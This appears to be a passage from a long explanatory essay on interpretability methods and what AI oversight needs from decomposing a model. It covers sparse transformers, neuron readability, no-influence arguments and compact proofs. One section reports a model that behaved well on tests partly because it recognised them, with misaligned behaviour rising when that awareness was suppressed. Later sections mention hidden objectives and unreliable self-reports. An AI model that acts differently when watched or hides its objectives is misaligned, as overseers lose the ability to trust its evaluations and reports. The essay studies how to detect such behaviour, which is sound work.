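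In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), Enrico Parisini and colleagues developed two measures of leakage, one for information about the final answer and one for information about other concepts. The measures predicted well how a model would respond when someone corrected its concepts. The paper also reports substantial leakage in concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a whole vector, at every setting tested. This is expected, since a vector has much more room for unlabeled information than a single number. Steerling-8B, the language model with over 33,000 named concepts, could also have leakage. Matching the labels during training shows that a concept contains the information its name describes, but not that it contains nothing else.

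### Reading a network from its weights

Names chosen in advance can be wrong, so another approach is to give the network a form that people can analyse exactly and then see what it has learned. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) does this with an architecture called the χ-net.

An ordinary network is hard to read from its weights because the effect of a nonlinear unit, such as a ReLU neuron, depends on the input. A χ-net gets its nonlinearity from multiplication instead. Each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of the same inputs and multiplies them. With inputs x and y, a unit might compute

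(x + 2y)(3x − y) = 3x² + 5xy − 2y²

This can be written as a table, which Dooms and colleagues call an interaction matrix:

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 2.5 |
| y | 2.5 | −2 |

The two entries of 2.5 each contribute half of the 5xy term. The table describes what the unit computes for every possible input, and nobody needs to run the network to find it. Dooms and colleagues also add a constant input of 1, so that a unit can compute plain sums as well as products.

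Stacking such layers gives polynomials of rapidly rising degree, up to 8 with three layers. But if we treat every use of an input as a separate copy, the whole network is linear in each copy, so the tools of linear algebra apply to all the layers at once. Dooms and colleagues use these tools in an algorithm called ODT, which finds new axes for the connections between layers, ranks them by how much they contribute to the network as a whole, and deletes the least important ones.

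The architecture therefore fixes the form of the computation, but training determines what each axis represents. Dooms and colleagues tested this architecture on identifying digits in photographs of house numbers. Their main model had three layers with 256 dimensions each and identified about 85 percent of the digits correctly. They could delete about 70 percent of the dimensions without losing accuracy.

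A common method that analyses each layer separately missed most of this structure. It found between 83 and 229 effective dimensions at the four connections, whereas ODT found between 2 and 13. Interactions with the constant made up about 90 percent of the first two layers, by one measure of size, so these layers did little more than add up their inputs. Gauderis and colleagues point out that one can often merge several layers into one or split one into several, so a network's depth is an implementation choice. It would have been wrong to treat this network's three layers as three steps of reasoning.

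Because the early layers were nearly linear, Dooms and colleagues could translate the patterns the last layer responded to back into images. The strongest pattern for each digit looked like a typical example of it. They also explained a borderline decision about a 3 that looked rather like a 9. A pattern for 9 contributed the most, but many small patterns counted against 9, so the model narrowly classified the image as a 3.

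This is good evidence that one can extract meaningful parts from this network without first guessing what they are. It is weaker evidence that people can understand the model, since the researchers judged the patterns by eye and did not test whether anyone could use them to predict the model's mistakes. Patterns that counted against a digit were somewhat harder to interpret. One such pattern for a 5 was a stroke that would close the top and turn the digit into a 9.

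Dooms and colleagues' abstract describes the accuracy of χ-nets as equal to that of ordinary networks, but with one to four layers, the χ-nets were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate. A linear model reached only 23 percent accuracy, so the multiplications are clearly important. Size is the bigger question, because ODT's running time grows with the fourth power of a layer's width, and memory becomes a problem even earlier for wide models. Dooms and colleagues also expect deeper networks to contain complicated interactions across layers that will be harder to understand. The exact mathematics would still apply to such a network, but a polynomial with a huge number of terms could be as unhelpful to a reader as the merged adder.

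The χ-net paper also argues that interpretability should look for the mechanisms that are important in the model, whether or not people find them easy to understand. This is a sensible way to support premise 2, but it doesn't guarantee premise 3. In this case, the important patterns happened to be strokes and digits, which people can recognize.

### Wiring that follows grammar

Bob Coecke's DisCoCirc ("distributional compositional circuits") derives its wiring from the input text. Each character in a story gets a wire, and each verb is a box on the wires of the characters it involves. For "Alice walks north. Bob walks south. Alice follows Bob", the wires for Alice and Bob each pass through a "walks" box and then meet in a "follows" box.

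Tiffany Duneau and colleagues built such a model for stories of this kind in *Scalable and Interpretable Quantum Natural Language Processing* (2024). The boxes were small quantum circuits, and the model had to determine whether two characters ended up going in the same direction. The team trained the boxes on short stories, then combined them to represent longer stories, some of which they ran on a quantum computer. The model succeeded on the longer stories, but GPT-4 and the transformers the team trained for comparison did not.

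If Claire is also in the story, the wiring guarantees that "Alice follows Bob" can't change her direction, because the sentence has no effect on her wire. Anyone can see this from the diagram, whatever the boxes contain. In an ordinary transformer, by contrast, any earlier word can affect how the model represents a later one.

But the wiring doesn't establish that the "follows" box means following. To check, one can examine whether the box gives Alice's wire Bob's direction and leaves the direction on Bob's wire unchanged. This is possible because each word has its own small operation that can be studied separately. Duneau and colleagues used this to examine how the learned words represented directions and how the words interacted.

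The researchers wrote the stories themselves, using a handful of sentence patterns and a vocabulary small enough that every box can be inspected. Ordinary prose contains thousands of verbs, many of them ambiguous, and facts about the world that don't belong to any one wire. It isn't clear that boxes trained on such text would be as easy to check.

### Fewer connections

In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make ordinary language models easier to understand without naming any of their parts. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing almost all of the weights to be zero (all but about one in a thousand in the sparsest models). Each neuron could connect to only a few others, but training still determined which connections remained and what they did.

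The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks that each required choosing between two possible next tokens. For each task, they deleted as many parts of the model as they could while keeping its performance above a fixed level, replacing each deleted part's activity with its average. The remaining parts formed the circuit for that task. When sparse and ordinary models predicted text equally well overall, the circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller.

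One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this task can be described completely in terms a programmer would use. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Near the end of the network, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the place where the closing mark belongs.

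Another circuit averaged a signal over the preceding text to help the model track how deeply nested a list was. The team predicted that a long enough list would dilute the average and make the model underestimate the depth, and it did. Predicting a new mistake is a better test of an explanation than finding a small circuit alone, because many circuits may fit the same behavior, as the XOR networks showed, but a wrong explanation would probably not have predicted the mistake.

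For more complicated tasks, such as keeping track of a variable's type, the circuits were larger and the explanations were only partial. Leo Gao and colleagues estimate that the sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models with similar abilities. Larger sparse models offered a better trade-off between ability and circuit size, but the team could not get beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. They also tried linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary model to help explain the ordinary one, but the results were preliminary.

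Florent Draye and colleagues reduced the drawbacks of sparsity by applying it only to attention. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), they started from trained models with up to a billion parameters and kept only about 0.3 percent of the attention connections, without making the models worse at predicting text. Circuits for particular tasks then had up to 100 times fewer connections. This is encouraging for work on larger models, though researchers would still have to work out what the connected components do.

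Changing a model's architecture to make some features easier to understand can make others harder to see. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic changed the function that a language model's neurons apply to their inputs. The share of neurons for which a person could quickly guess a clear meaning rose from 35 to 60 percent, and the model performed as well as before. But they found signs that the change had made other features harder to see.

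### Readable neurons that nobody designed

In all these cases, someone changed the architecture or training to get readable parts. In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that the neurons in ordinary networks are already readable parts.

Many researchers had given up on interpreting individual neurons because of polysemanticity, meaning that one neuron seems to serve several unrelated functions. The standard example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained second models to separate the concepts, and studied those instead of the neurons.

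Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that much of this evidence was misread. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the original examples. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. The improvements were meant to help deep layers learn, not to make neurons readable.

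The old and new versions are both compositional, with similar parts and the same capacity, yet only one has a readable last layer. So the architecture does affect premise 3, but through details unrelated to whether it is compositional.

Cammarata also reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, in which a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted as separate "poles." Roughly 90 percent of the poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

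Part of the difference comes from how one decides what counts as a single job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Someone who saw only the final neuron might call these jobs unrelated, but its history connects them. In other cases, the difference came from limits in the tools. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs because the tool covered only earlier words, while the neuron was also predicting that the next word would be "boat".

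Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 percent figure depends on such choices and on how many weak activations one includes, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. But if researchers can define "related" loosely enough, they can describe almost any neuron as having one function, so the claim needs tests that could show a description is wrong.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from another model in the same family, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model, given only the description, distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is not very hard. Random text is unlikely to mention Colorado, for example, so a description of a neuron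 that fires on mentions of Colorado could be much too broad and still pass.

Tigges and colleagues' other tests are more demanding. They switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with ones predicted from the descriptions, which repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. They also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. Even so, they say that some neurons really are polysemantic.

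Anthropic published related evidence in November. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" when the model has to name either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs that activate it cover two unrelated subjects, but its contribution is the same for both. An earlier automated description of the neuron, based on those inputs, doesn't mention John.

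In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented something related to the fact. This suggests that a fact can be spread over many parts of a model and still be readable.

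The 1 percent figure does not measure how many neurons have a single job, because a neuron that contributed unrelated things at different times would pass, as long as it never contributed both at once. The figure also depends on the Jacobian lens, a method for translating a model's internal vectors into concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the lens averages over many positions in a text, some of which add enough noise to distort the result. They have since developed a version that filters out much of the noise.

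In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons for practical tasks. The neurons they selected by meaning usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. This suggests that the readings contain real information.

### Objections to the neuron results

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports two more objections. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of what goes on inside the best models.

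Hilton's estimate and Cammarata's 90 percent don't necessarily conflict. A researcher could correctly label nearly every neuron and still understand very little of what the neurons do together, as with the transistors of the MOS 6502.

The number of neurons involved makes this a serious concern. Tigges and colleagues found that deleting the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the model's experts made its predictions only 2.9 percent worse. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to stay within the same 2.9 percent loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every one of these neurons had a perfect label,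 a person who spent ten seconds on each would need 33 days to read the labels for a single token.

The rise was much smaller in some other families, only 1.4-fold in Granite, though the Granite models also differed less in size. inneratom-ai also found that the original measurement had left one block of neurons untouched. With that block included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under the same rule, or 12 percent if the neurons are chosen differently. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the tokens with a simple statistical method made the neurons look almost as selective. No one has yet run that check on the model from Goodfire's study, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

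The connections between neurons may also be harder to interpret than the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects little superposition in the neurons, partly because it would create too much interference, but expects something like it in the residual stream. The residual stream is the list of numbers that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to, so it connects neurons in different layers. If Linsefors is right, individual neurons could be easy to name even though the residual stream connecting them carries many things at once.

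A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained two steering vectors that each made a language model do a particular task. When he added them together, the model did a third, unrelated task. A single vector could also produce four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. These results show that testing two parts separately isn't enough to predict what they will do together, but Hewitt constructed the vectors deliberately, so a model's own neurons may not behave this way.

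It is also unknown how far the findings apply to the most capable models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that companies keep these models' architectures secret, but expects at least some of the work to transfer. Cammarata reports similar results for open models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

### Why some parts did their jobs

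Designers have had the least success when they named a part for its intended function but left the network another way to get the right answer. With a flexible counter, the network could answer correctly even if find[dogs] did not find dogs, and the decimals in a concept score let the second stage use unlabeled information. In both cases, the remedy was to restrict what a part could do, by using a counter that can only add or a concept that can only be yes or no. This usually reduced accuracy somewhat, because the lost flexibility had been helping the network get answers right.

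The sparse transformers succeeded for a related reason. They had so few connections that they could have closed a quotation in only a few ways. The researchers did not assign a neuron to quotation marks in advance, and named it only after seeing what it did. Naming parts after training avoids labels that training ignores, but again risks people seeing meanings that aren't there. The most convincing results therefore come from tests that a wrong name would probably have failed, such as predicting that a long list would confuse the model or writing a text that activates a neuron more strongly than any known text.

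Direct supervision also worked where people could specify the intermediate results. It helped the text modules, and it makes concept bottleneck models better than unlabeled ones despite the leakage. But it requires someone to know the right steps beforehand, which is realistic for counting dogs or grading a knee and much less so for everything a language model does.

The neuron results are an exception to most of this, since nobody restricted those networks or supervised their neurons. If these results hold up, premise 3 is true of many more models than people thought, for reasons researchers are only beginning to investigate. But the full explanations still come from small models and narrow tasks. Researchers can now describe many of the parts of a large language model, but they have no comparable account of how hundreds of thousands of those parts produce the next word.

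## What oversight needs from a decomposition

People who oversee an AI system have to check what it does and correct it when something goes wrong. They can do this without understanding everything inside the system, as long as they have good grounds for their answers to a few questions:

- What produced this output?
- What will the system do with unfamiliar inputs?
- If someone repairs a fault, what else will change?
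- Is there something the system never does, whatever the input?

Each question has different requirements for how people divide the system into parts, and some of these requirements are unrelated to whether anyone can interpret the parts.

Suppose the bank adds a chat assistant made of three models. The finder reads a customer's question and picks help articles. The writer reads the question and the articles and writes the reply. The checker reads the question and the customer's private records, and alerts the bank's staff if it suspects fraud. From bottom to top:

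```
      reply              alert
        |                  |
    [ writer ]        [ checker ]
     |      |           |     |
     |  [ finder ]      |     |
     |      |           |     |
     +---- copy --------+     |
            |                 |
         question          records
```

Each box contains a large neural network that nobody at the bank can interpret.

### Where one reply came from

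A customer asks what it costs to close her savings account early. The assistant says 40 euros, but closing it early is free. An analyst suspects that the finder picked an article about a different kind of account.

She can test this by giving the writer the right article and keeping everything else the same. If the reply changes to "nothing", her explanation is causally faithful, because the article made the difference. If the reply is still 40 euros, the wrong article can't be the whole explanation. The writer may have learned the fee from its training data.

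The finder and the writer are separate programs, so the analyst didn't draw the boundary between them to suit her theory. Inside the writer she would have no such boundary to rely on, so she would need independent evidence for any parts she identified. Otherwise she could end up with one of many explanations that fit equally well, as with the XOR network.

She also needs labels that the customer or a manager can understand, since the answer is for them. But she can ignore most of the system. If thousands of neurons in the writer made no difference to this reply, it doesn't matter here that nobody knows what they are for.

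### Unfamiliar inputs

People can predict how the assistant will handle a new kind of question only if they know that its parts will keep doing the same jobs. The number in the rebuilt loan model did not, since it meant one thing for employees and another for students.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how stable such roles are in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Other researchers had labeled two of its attention heads "duplicate token heads" because both seemed to attend from a repeated word to its earlier occurrence. For 60 sentences in which a name occurs twice, Zhang and colleagues calculated whether each head would keep attending most to the same word if the numbers representing the sentence changed very slightly. The calculation covers every possible change up to a given size, so it can guarantee stability within that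 range, which testing a sample of changes can't do. The guarantee held in all 60 sentences for one head but in only one sentence for the other.

The contrast is slightly weaker than it looks. The weaker head matched its label in only 36 of the 60 sentences to begin with, and a head can be stable even if the method fails to prove it. When Zhang and colleagues allowed changes four times as large, they could no longer guarantee that the better head was stable either. A slight change to a familiar sentence is also a much easier test than a new kind of question.

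When a prediction combines descriptions of many parts, people need a limit on the total error as well as stable roles, because small errors can grow from one part to the next, as they did in the row of ten boxes that each doubled its input. The reasoning must also be practical to carry out, and the hardness results on circuits and networks show that this isn't guaranteed.

Readable labels help people guess which unfamiliar inputs might cause trouble, but predicting the model's behavior doesn't require them, because someone could simulate the parts accurately without naming them.

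### Repairs and further training

Suppose the bank replaces the finder with a better one. The finder can affect the replies only through the articles it picks, so the staff can run both versions on old questions and compare the lists. Where the lists are the same, the writer receives the same input as before. The comparison is easy because the interface is narrow, like the single carry in the adder. If the finder passed on 512 unlabeled numbers instead, there would be small differences throughout, and the staff would have no simple way to tell which mattered.

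A repair can also change less than people expect, because another part of the model does the same job. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, studied how a model the size of GPT-2 small closes a quotation with the right kind of mark. Two attention heads seemed to be responsible, but with both removed, the model still produced the right mark for 1,256 of 1,280 prompts, so a backup route already covered 98 percent of them. An overseer who deleted the two heads to remove the behaviour would hardly have affected it.

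Further training can make a correct explanation out of date. Somani replaced the two heads with short programs whose workings were known exactly, then trained the whole model to recover its performance. The model got all 1,280 prompts right again, but removing the programs now made no difference. Training had extended the backup route to cover the last 24 prompts, so the programs no longer explained the model's behavior. Somani then froze all the weights except those in the programs, which stopped training from creating a new route around them. Developers who can't freeze most of a model have to repeat their tests after each round of training.

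### Things the system never does

A single exception refutes a claim that a system never does something. Supporting such a claim therefore requires a decomposition that explains everything in the system that could produce an exception.

Somani's work also shows how much a small remainder can matter. The same model can close both quotations and brackets, and Somani searched for a small circuit that always picks the right bracket. A circuit chosen on 256 prompts got 247 of 256 fresh prompts right. The next circuit, chosen using more prompts, got 255 of 256. The circuit that finally passed a fresh test, with 512 out of 512, included all 144 of the model's attention heads. A circuit that is right 255 times out of 256 would be an excellent explanation for most purposes, but it can't support a claim that the model never makes a particular mistake.

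A proof about a model's behaviour doesn't require labels for the inner parts. Nor does it have to use the parts people would naturally say produce the behaviour. A proof based on a strange decomposition is still valid if the decomposition computes exactly the same function as the model. But someone has to define the behaviour exactly before anyone can prove it.

| Question | What the decomposition needs | Are readable labels necessary? |
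|---|---|---|
| What produced this output? | independent evidence for the parts, causal faithfulness | yes, for the parts that mattered |
| What will happen with unfamiliar inputs? | the same two, plus stable roles, bounded error and affordable reasoning | no, but they help people decide what to test |
| What else will a repair change? | causal faithfulness, narrow interfaces, coverage of backup routes, validity after further training | only to find the fault |
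| Does the system never do this? | full coverage, a limit on the worst possible error, affordable reasoning | no, but the behaviour needs an exact definition |

### What a missing connection proves

The bank promises its customers that the assistant's replies never reveal anything from their private records. With q for the question and r for the records, the diagram amounts to two equations:

reply = writer(q, finder(q))

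alert = checker(q, r)

The records don't appear in the first equation, so changing them can't change the reply.

Tull and colleagues call this a no-influence argument. They say an input has no influence on an output if the other inputs alone determine that output once we ignore all the other outputs. They show that people can see this in a diagram whenever no path leads from the input to the output. In the assistant, if we ignore the alert, we no longer need the checker and can delete it. The records then no longer connect to any output, so we can delete them too. The remaining diagram computes the reply from the question.

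This argument doesn't require anyone to look inside the boxes. It holds for networks of any size, and it still holds after the bank retrains them, provided the bank doesn't add a connection. Only the outer wires need labels, so that people know which one carries the records.

The diagram must show every connection. If the checker and the writer share a memory, or if the writer can read the staff's alerts, the diagram is missing a path. The argument also covers only the records the assistant receives while it runs. If the bank trained the writer on old customer files, some of their contents may be stored in its weights.

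Arguments that an input has no influence on an output usually fail inside each box. Tull and colleagues point out that in a fully connected network, every input typically has at least some effect on every output. Researchers can measure how strong these effects are, but a weak effect does not give the same guarantee as no effect. Designers who want to use a no-influence argument therefore usually have to leave out the relevant connection from the start.

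The bank would also like to promise that the assistant never gives misleading advice. Suppose an article states that closing a savings account is free after the first year. One writer replies, "It's free after the first year", and another replies, "It's free", which misleads any customer who opened her account last month. Both writers fit into the same box, with the same wires going in and out, so no fact about the wiring can settle whether the advice is misleading. The missing connection to the records can even make misleading advice more likely, because the writer can't tell when this customer opened her account.

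The bank could add a wire from the checker to the writer that carries only a yes or a no, so that the writer can be more careful when the checker flags possible fraud. The records can then influence the reply, but only slightly. If the writer is deterministic, each question has at most two possible replies, whatever the records contain. A badly trained checker could still leak a four-digit PIN over a long conversation, but it would need at least 14 replies, because 13 yes/no answers distinguish only 8,192 possibilities and there are 10,000 PINs. A wire carrying 512 numbers could leak the PIN in a single reply. Even one number is enough if it has several decimals, as the concept bottleneck models showed, so the system has to force the value to be yes or no.

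### Contracts between parts

Many useful guarantees depend on both what the parts do and how they connect. Software engineers often prove them with assume-guarantee reasoning, a method developed in the early 1980s for concurrent programs. Each part gets a contract stating what it guarantees if its inputs meet certain assumptions. In the simplest case, if the first part always guarantees A, and the second guarantees G whenever A holds, the two together guarantee G.

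The bank might want to prove that every amount of money in a reply is on its current price list. It can divide the proof into three contracts:

- The finder only ever returns articles from an approved folder.
- Every amount in that folder is on the price list.
- If every amount in the articles is on the price list, so is every amount in the reply.

The finder's contract is easy to enforce. The finder can output article numbers, and an ordinary program can fetch those articles from the folder and nowhere else. A script can check the folder every night. The writer's contract is much harder to prove because the writer is a large neural network. But the bank can add a simple filter that blocks any reply with an amount that isn't in the articles, and then it only has to prove that the filter works.

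The staff can now prove the whole claim without knowing how the finder chooses articles or how the writer composes sentences. But the assistant could still quote the fee for the wrong kind of account, since that amount is on the price list too.

Contracts sometimes depend on each other in a circle, which can be harmless or can allow the system to stall. Suppose two parts have contracts that forbid each from passing on a private record unless the other has already passed one to it. If neither has a record at the start, neither can pass one on first without breaking its contract, so no record ever gets through. Suppose instead that each contract requires a part to answer once the other has answered. Then both parts can meet their contracts while waiting forever for the other to answer.

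An assumption doesn't have to use concepts that people understand. For a wire with 512 unlabeled numbers, it could state that each number lies between −1 and 1. It is hard to find an assumption that is loose enough for the first part to guarantee but strict enough to be useful to the second. Proving a contract for a learned part can also take a lot of computation. One way to reduce this is to prove the property for a smaller network that approximates the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) outlines a modular framework for such proofs, in which researchers also have to connect the proof about the smaller network to the original network.

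### Short proofs about a trained network

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether understanding a network's mechanism makes it easier to prove something about the network. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and a single attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

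The mechanism is simple. The head gives each number a weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. With 50, 49, 49 and 49, the 50 gets about 53 percent of the total weight, slightly more than the three 49s combined. If the other three numbers are 48s, the 50 gets about 80 percent.

Gross and colleagues then proved lower limits on the models' accuracy. Each proof combines a general argument that a certain calculation never overstates a model's accuracy with the result of running that calculation on the model's weights. Where the proof doesn't account for part of the model, it has to assume that this part does as much damage as it can. They tried 102 strategies, which included these three:

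| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| nothing, it just runs every possible input | about 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| the separate paths through the model | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| the explanation of how the head finds the largest number | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is much shorter because it only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers, rather than every combination of four numbers. The head computes a weighted average, so if the model is right about simpler sequences such as 50, 12, 12, 30 and 50, 7, 7, 30, it must also be right about 50, 12, 7, 30.

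The third proof replaces much of the detailed calculation with the simple explanation above. The models are almost always right, but the explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights. The proof has to assume the worst about these, which lowers the accuracy it can guarantee by nearly 30 percentage points. Some other proof strategies of about the same length guaranteed practically nothing. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for models that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents such proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a model's mechanism, because a good explanation should lead to a short proof with a strong guarantee.

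The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The head computes its weights by multiplying several matrices, each consisting of a simple pattern plus small leftovers. If a proof assumes the worst case for each matrix's leftovers separately, its error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guarantees nothing useful. The leftovers in the real model don't combine this badly, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why. If they are right, someone could understand everything explainable about a network and still be unable to prove much about it.

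Even the 95.31 percent guarantee is far too weak to show that failures are absent. There are about 16.8 million possible sequences, so the guarantee still allows the model to fail on nearly 800,000 of them. The actual number of failures averages only about 13,000.

Later work has produced stronger guarantees in narrower settings. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad and colleagues, 2026) uses tools for verifying neural networks to find circuits that provably agree with the model over a whole region of inputs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that both this approach and compact proofs still work only on small models. Somani proved exact results for a circuit in a larger model, but only after rebuilding part of the model and for a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. The circuit is known to fail on at least one input outside that list.

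Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behaviour. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center have made progress on this in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). Their method calculates a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any inputs. It tracks statistics such as the mean and variance of the activations from layer to layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of over 100.

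The method's advantage was larger for rarer events, which is promising for oversight, because a failure that happens once in a billion inputs will probably not show up in a million tests. But the networks had random weights, so the method still has to be shown to work on trained ones. An estimate that a failure is extremely rare is also weaker than a proof that it never happens.

### How much of a model people need to understand

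Researchers disagree about whether oversight requires a complete account of how a model works. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), calls the search for such an account ambitious interpretability. One of its main supporters is Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse transformers. Supporters argue that partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures. They accept that current methods are far from complete, so they propose starting with fairly loose tests of whether an explanation matches the model and making them stricter as the methods improve.

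Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to work towards complete accounts too. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the team now prefers to work on specific safety problems, using the simplest method that solves them. Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's usual tests had fallen to 0 percent, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in its activations that represented being tested, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They could do this without a full account of how the model recognises tests.

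This is a strong example because partial understanding corrected a mistake that could have had serious consequences. But the question was whether the behaviour exists, and one instance is enough to show that it does. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be higher than 8 percent, and the method could not have justified a claim that it was zero.

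Sparse autoencoders rewrite a model's activations as combinations of supposedly readable features. The team expected a classifier built from these features to handle unfamiliar kinds of data better than an ordinary classifier, but for the most part it didn't. The team had also spent much of 2024 improving how accurately the features reproduced the activations, and later found it hard to say what those improvements were good for.

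In a 2025 interview, Nanda said he did not see a realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, summarised the more modest hope as picking up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time, with other techniques to fill the gaps. That would be very useful for explaining outputs and finding faults, but it would not show that a dangerous concept is absent, because it could be one that people miss.

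One commenter on the DeepMind team's essay criticizes the pragmatic approach because they think researchers who always ask what will be useful soon are unlikely to make fundamental discoveries. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods have to compete with simpler methods that never look inside the model, so the work that survives is whatever outperforms them, whether or not it adds to anyone's understanding.

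Barez and colleagues don't favour one approach overall. They recommend the ambitious approach to people who want to guarantee that harmful behaviour is absent, but note that its results still come mainly from small, controlled settings. In support of the other approach, they report a 2026 study of models that become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow task. Certain internal features sometimes revealed the problem before behavioural tests did, and this early warning is useful even if nobody can explain the rest of the model.

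A claim of absence needs full coverage, as supporters of full understanding say, but full coverage doesn't always require understanding. The bank can prove, without interpreting any neurons, that private records stay out of the replies. Where it can't design such a guarantee into the wiring, it needs something like the proofs of Gross and colleagues, which nobody can yet produce for large models.

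### When AI systems do the reading

If a model has too many parts for people to read, AI systems could read them instead, like the agents that described neurons for Tigges and colleagues. People would then have to decide whether to believe the AI systems' reports. Barez and colleagues warn that a model can repeat the same mistake across every feature it describes, and that a long, rigorous-looking report can make people trust it too much. They suggest that experts check a random sample of the descriptions, for example 5 percent, without knowing which ones have already passed other tests.

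A sample like this gives a good estimate of how many descriptions are wrong, but it can easily miss a few important errors. Suppose a system describes 100,000 features, and ten of the descriptions hide something dangerous. A 5 percent sample has about a 60 percent chance of missing all ten (0.95^10). Barez and colleagues therefore also recommend testing the system on features whose functions people already know, and on features deliberately designed to fool it.

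People can also ask a model about itself. Barez and colleagues report that models trained to disclose hidden objectives can do so with high accuracy. But a 2026 study they cite found that models may give contradictory explanations when someone rephrases the question. They conclude that a self-report can suggest what to investigate but can't establish that a model has no hidden objective. A model that fails to report a hidden objective would give the same answer as a model that has none.

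The reports would be much more useful if people could check them without repeating the work. In a talk called *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross said people would need formal proof to trust an automated system that explains models. Finding a proof can take enormous effort, but a simple program can check it step by step, whether or not the system that found it was honest or competent. Checking can also be quick, as when Somani's program verified the quotation circuit on all 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. Gross named unstructured noise as the remaining bottleneck. A more capable AI system might not overcome it, because some true claims may have no short proof.

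People would still have to read the claim and decide whether it is the one they care about. An AI system might report that private records can't affect the bank assistant's replies. A short program could confirm this by following the wires, and the staff would only have to agree on which wire carries the records. If the system instead reported that the assistant never gives misleading advice, the staff would first have to find out what it counted as misleading.
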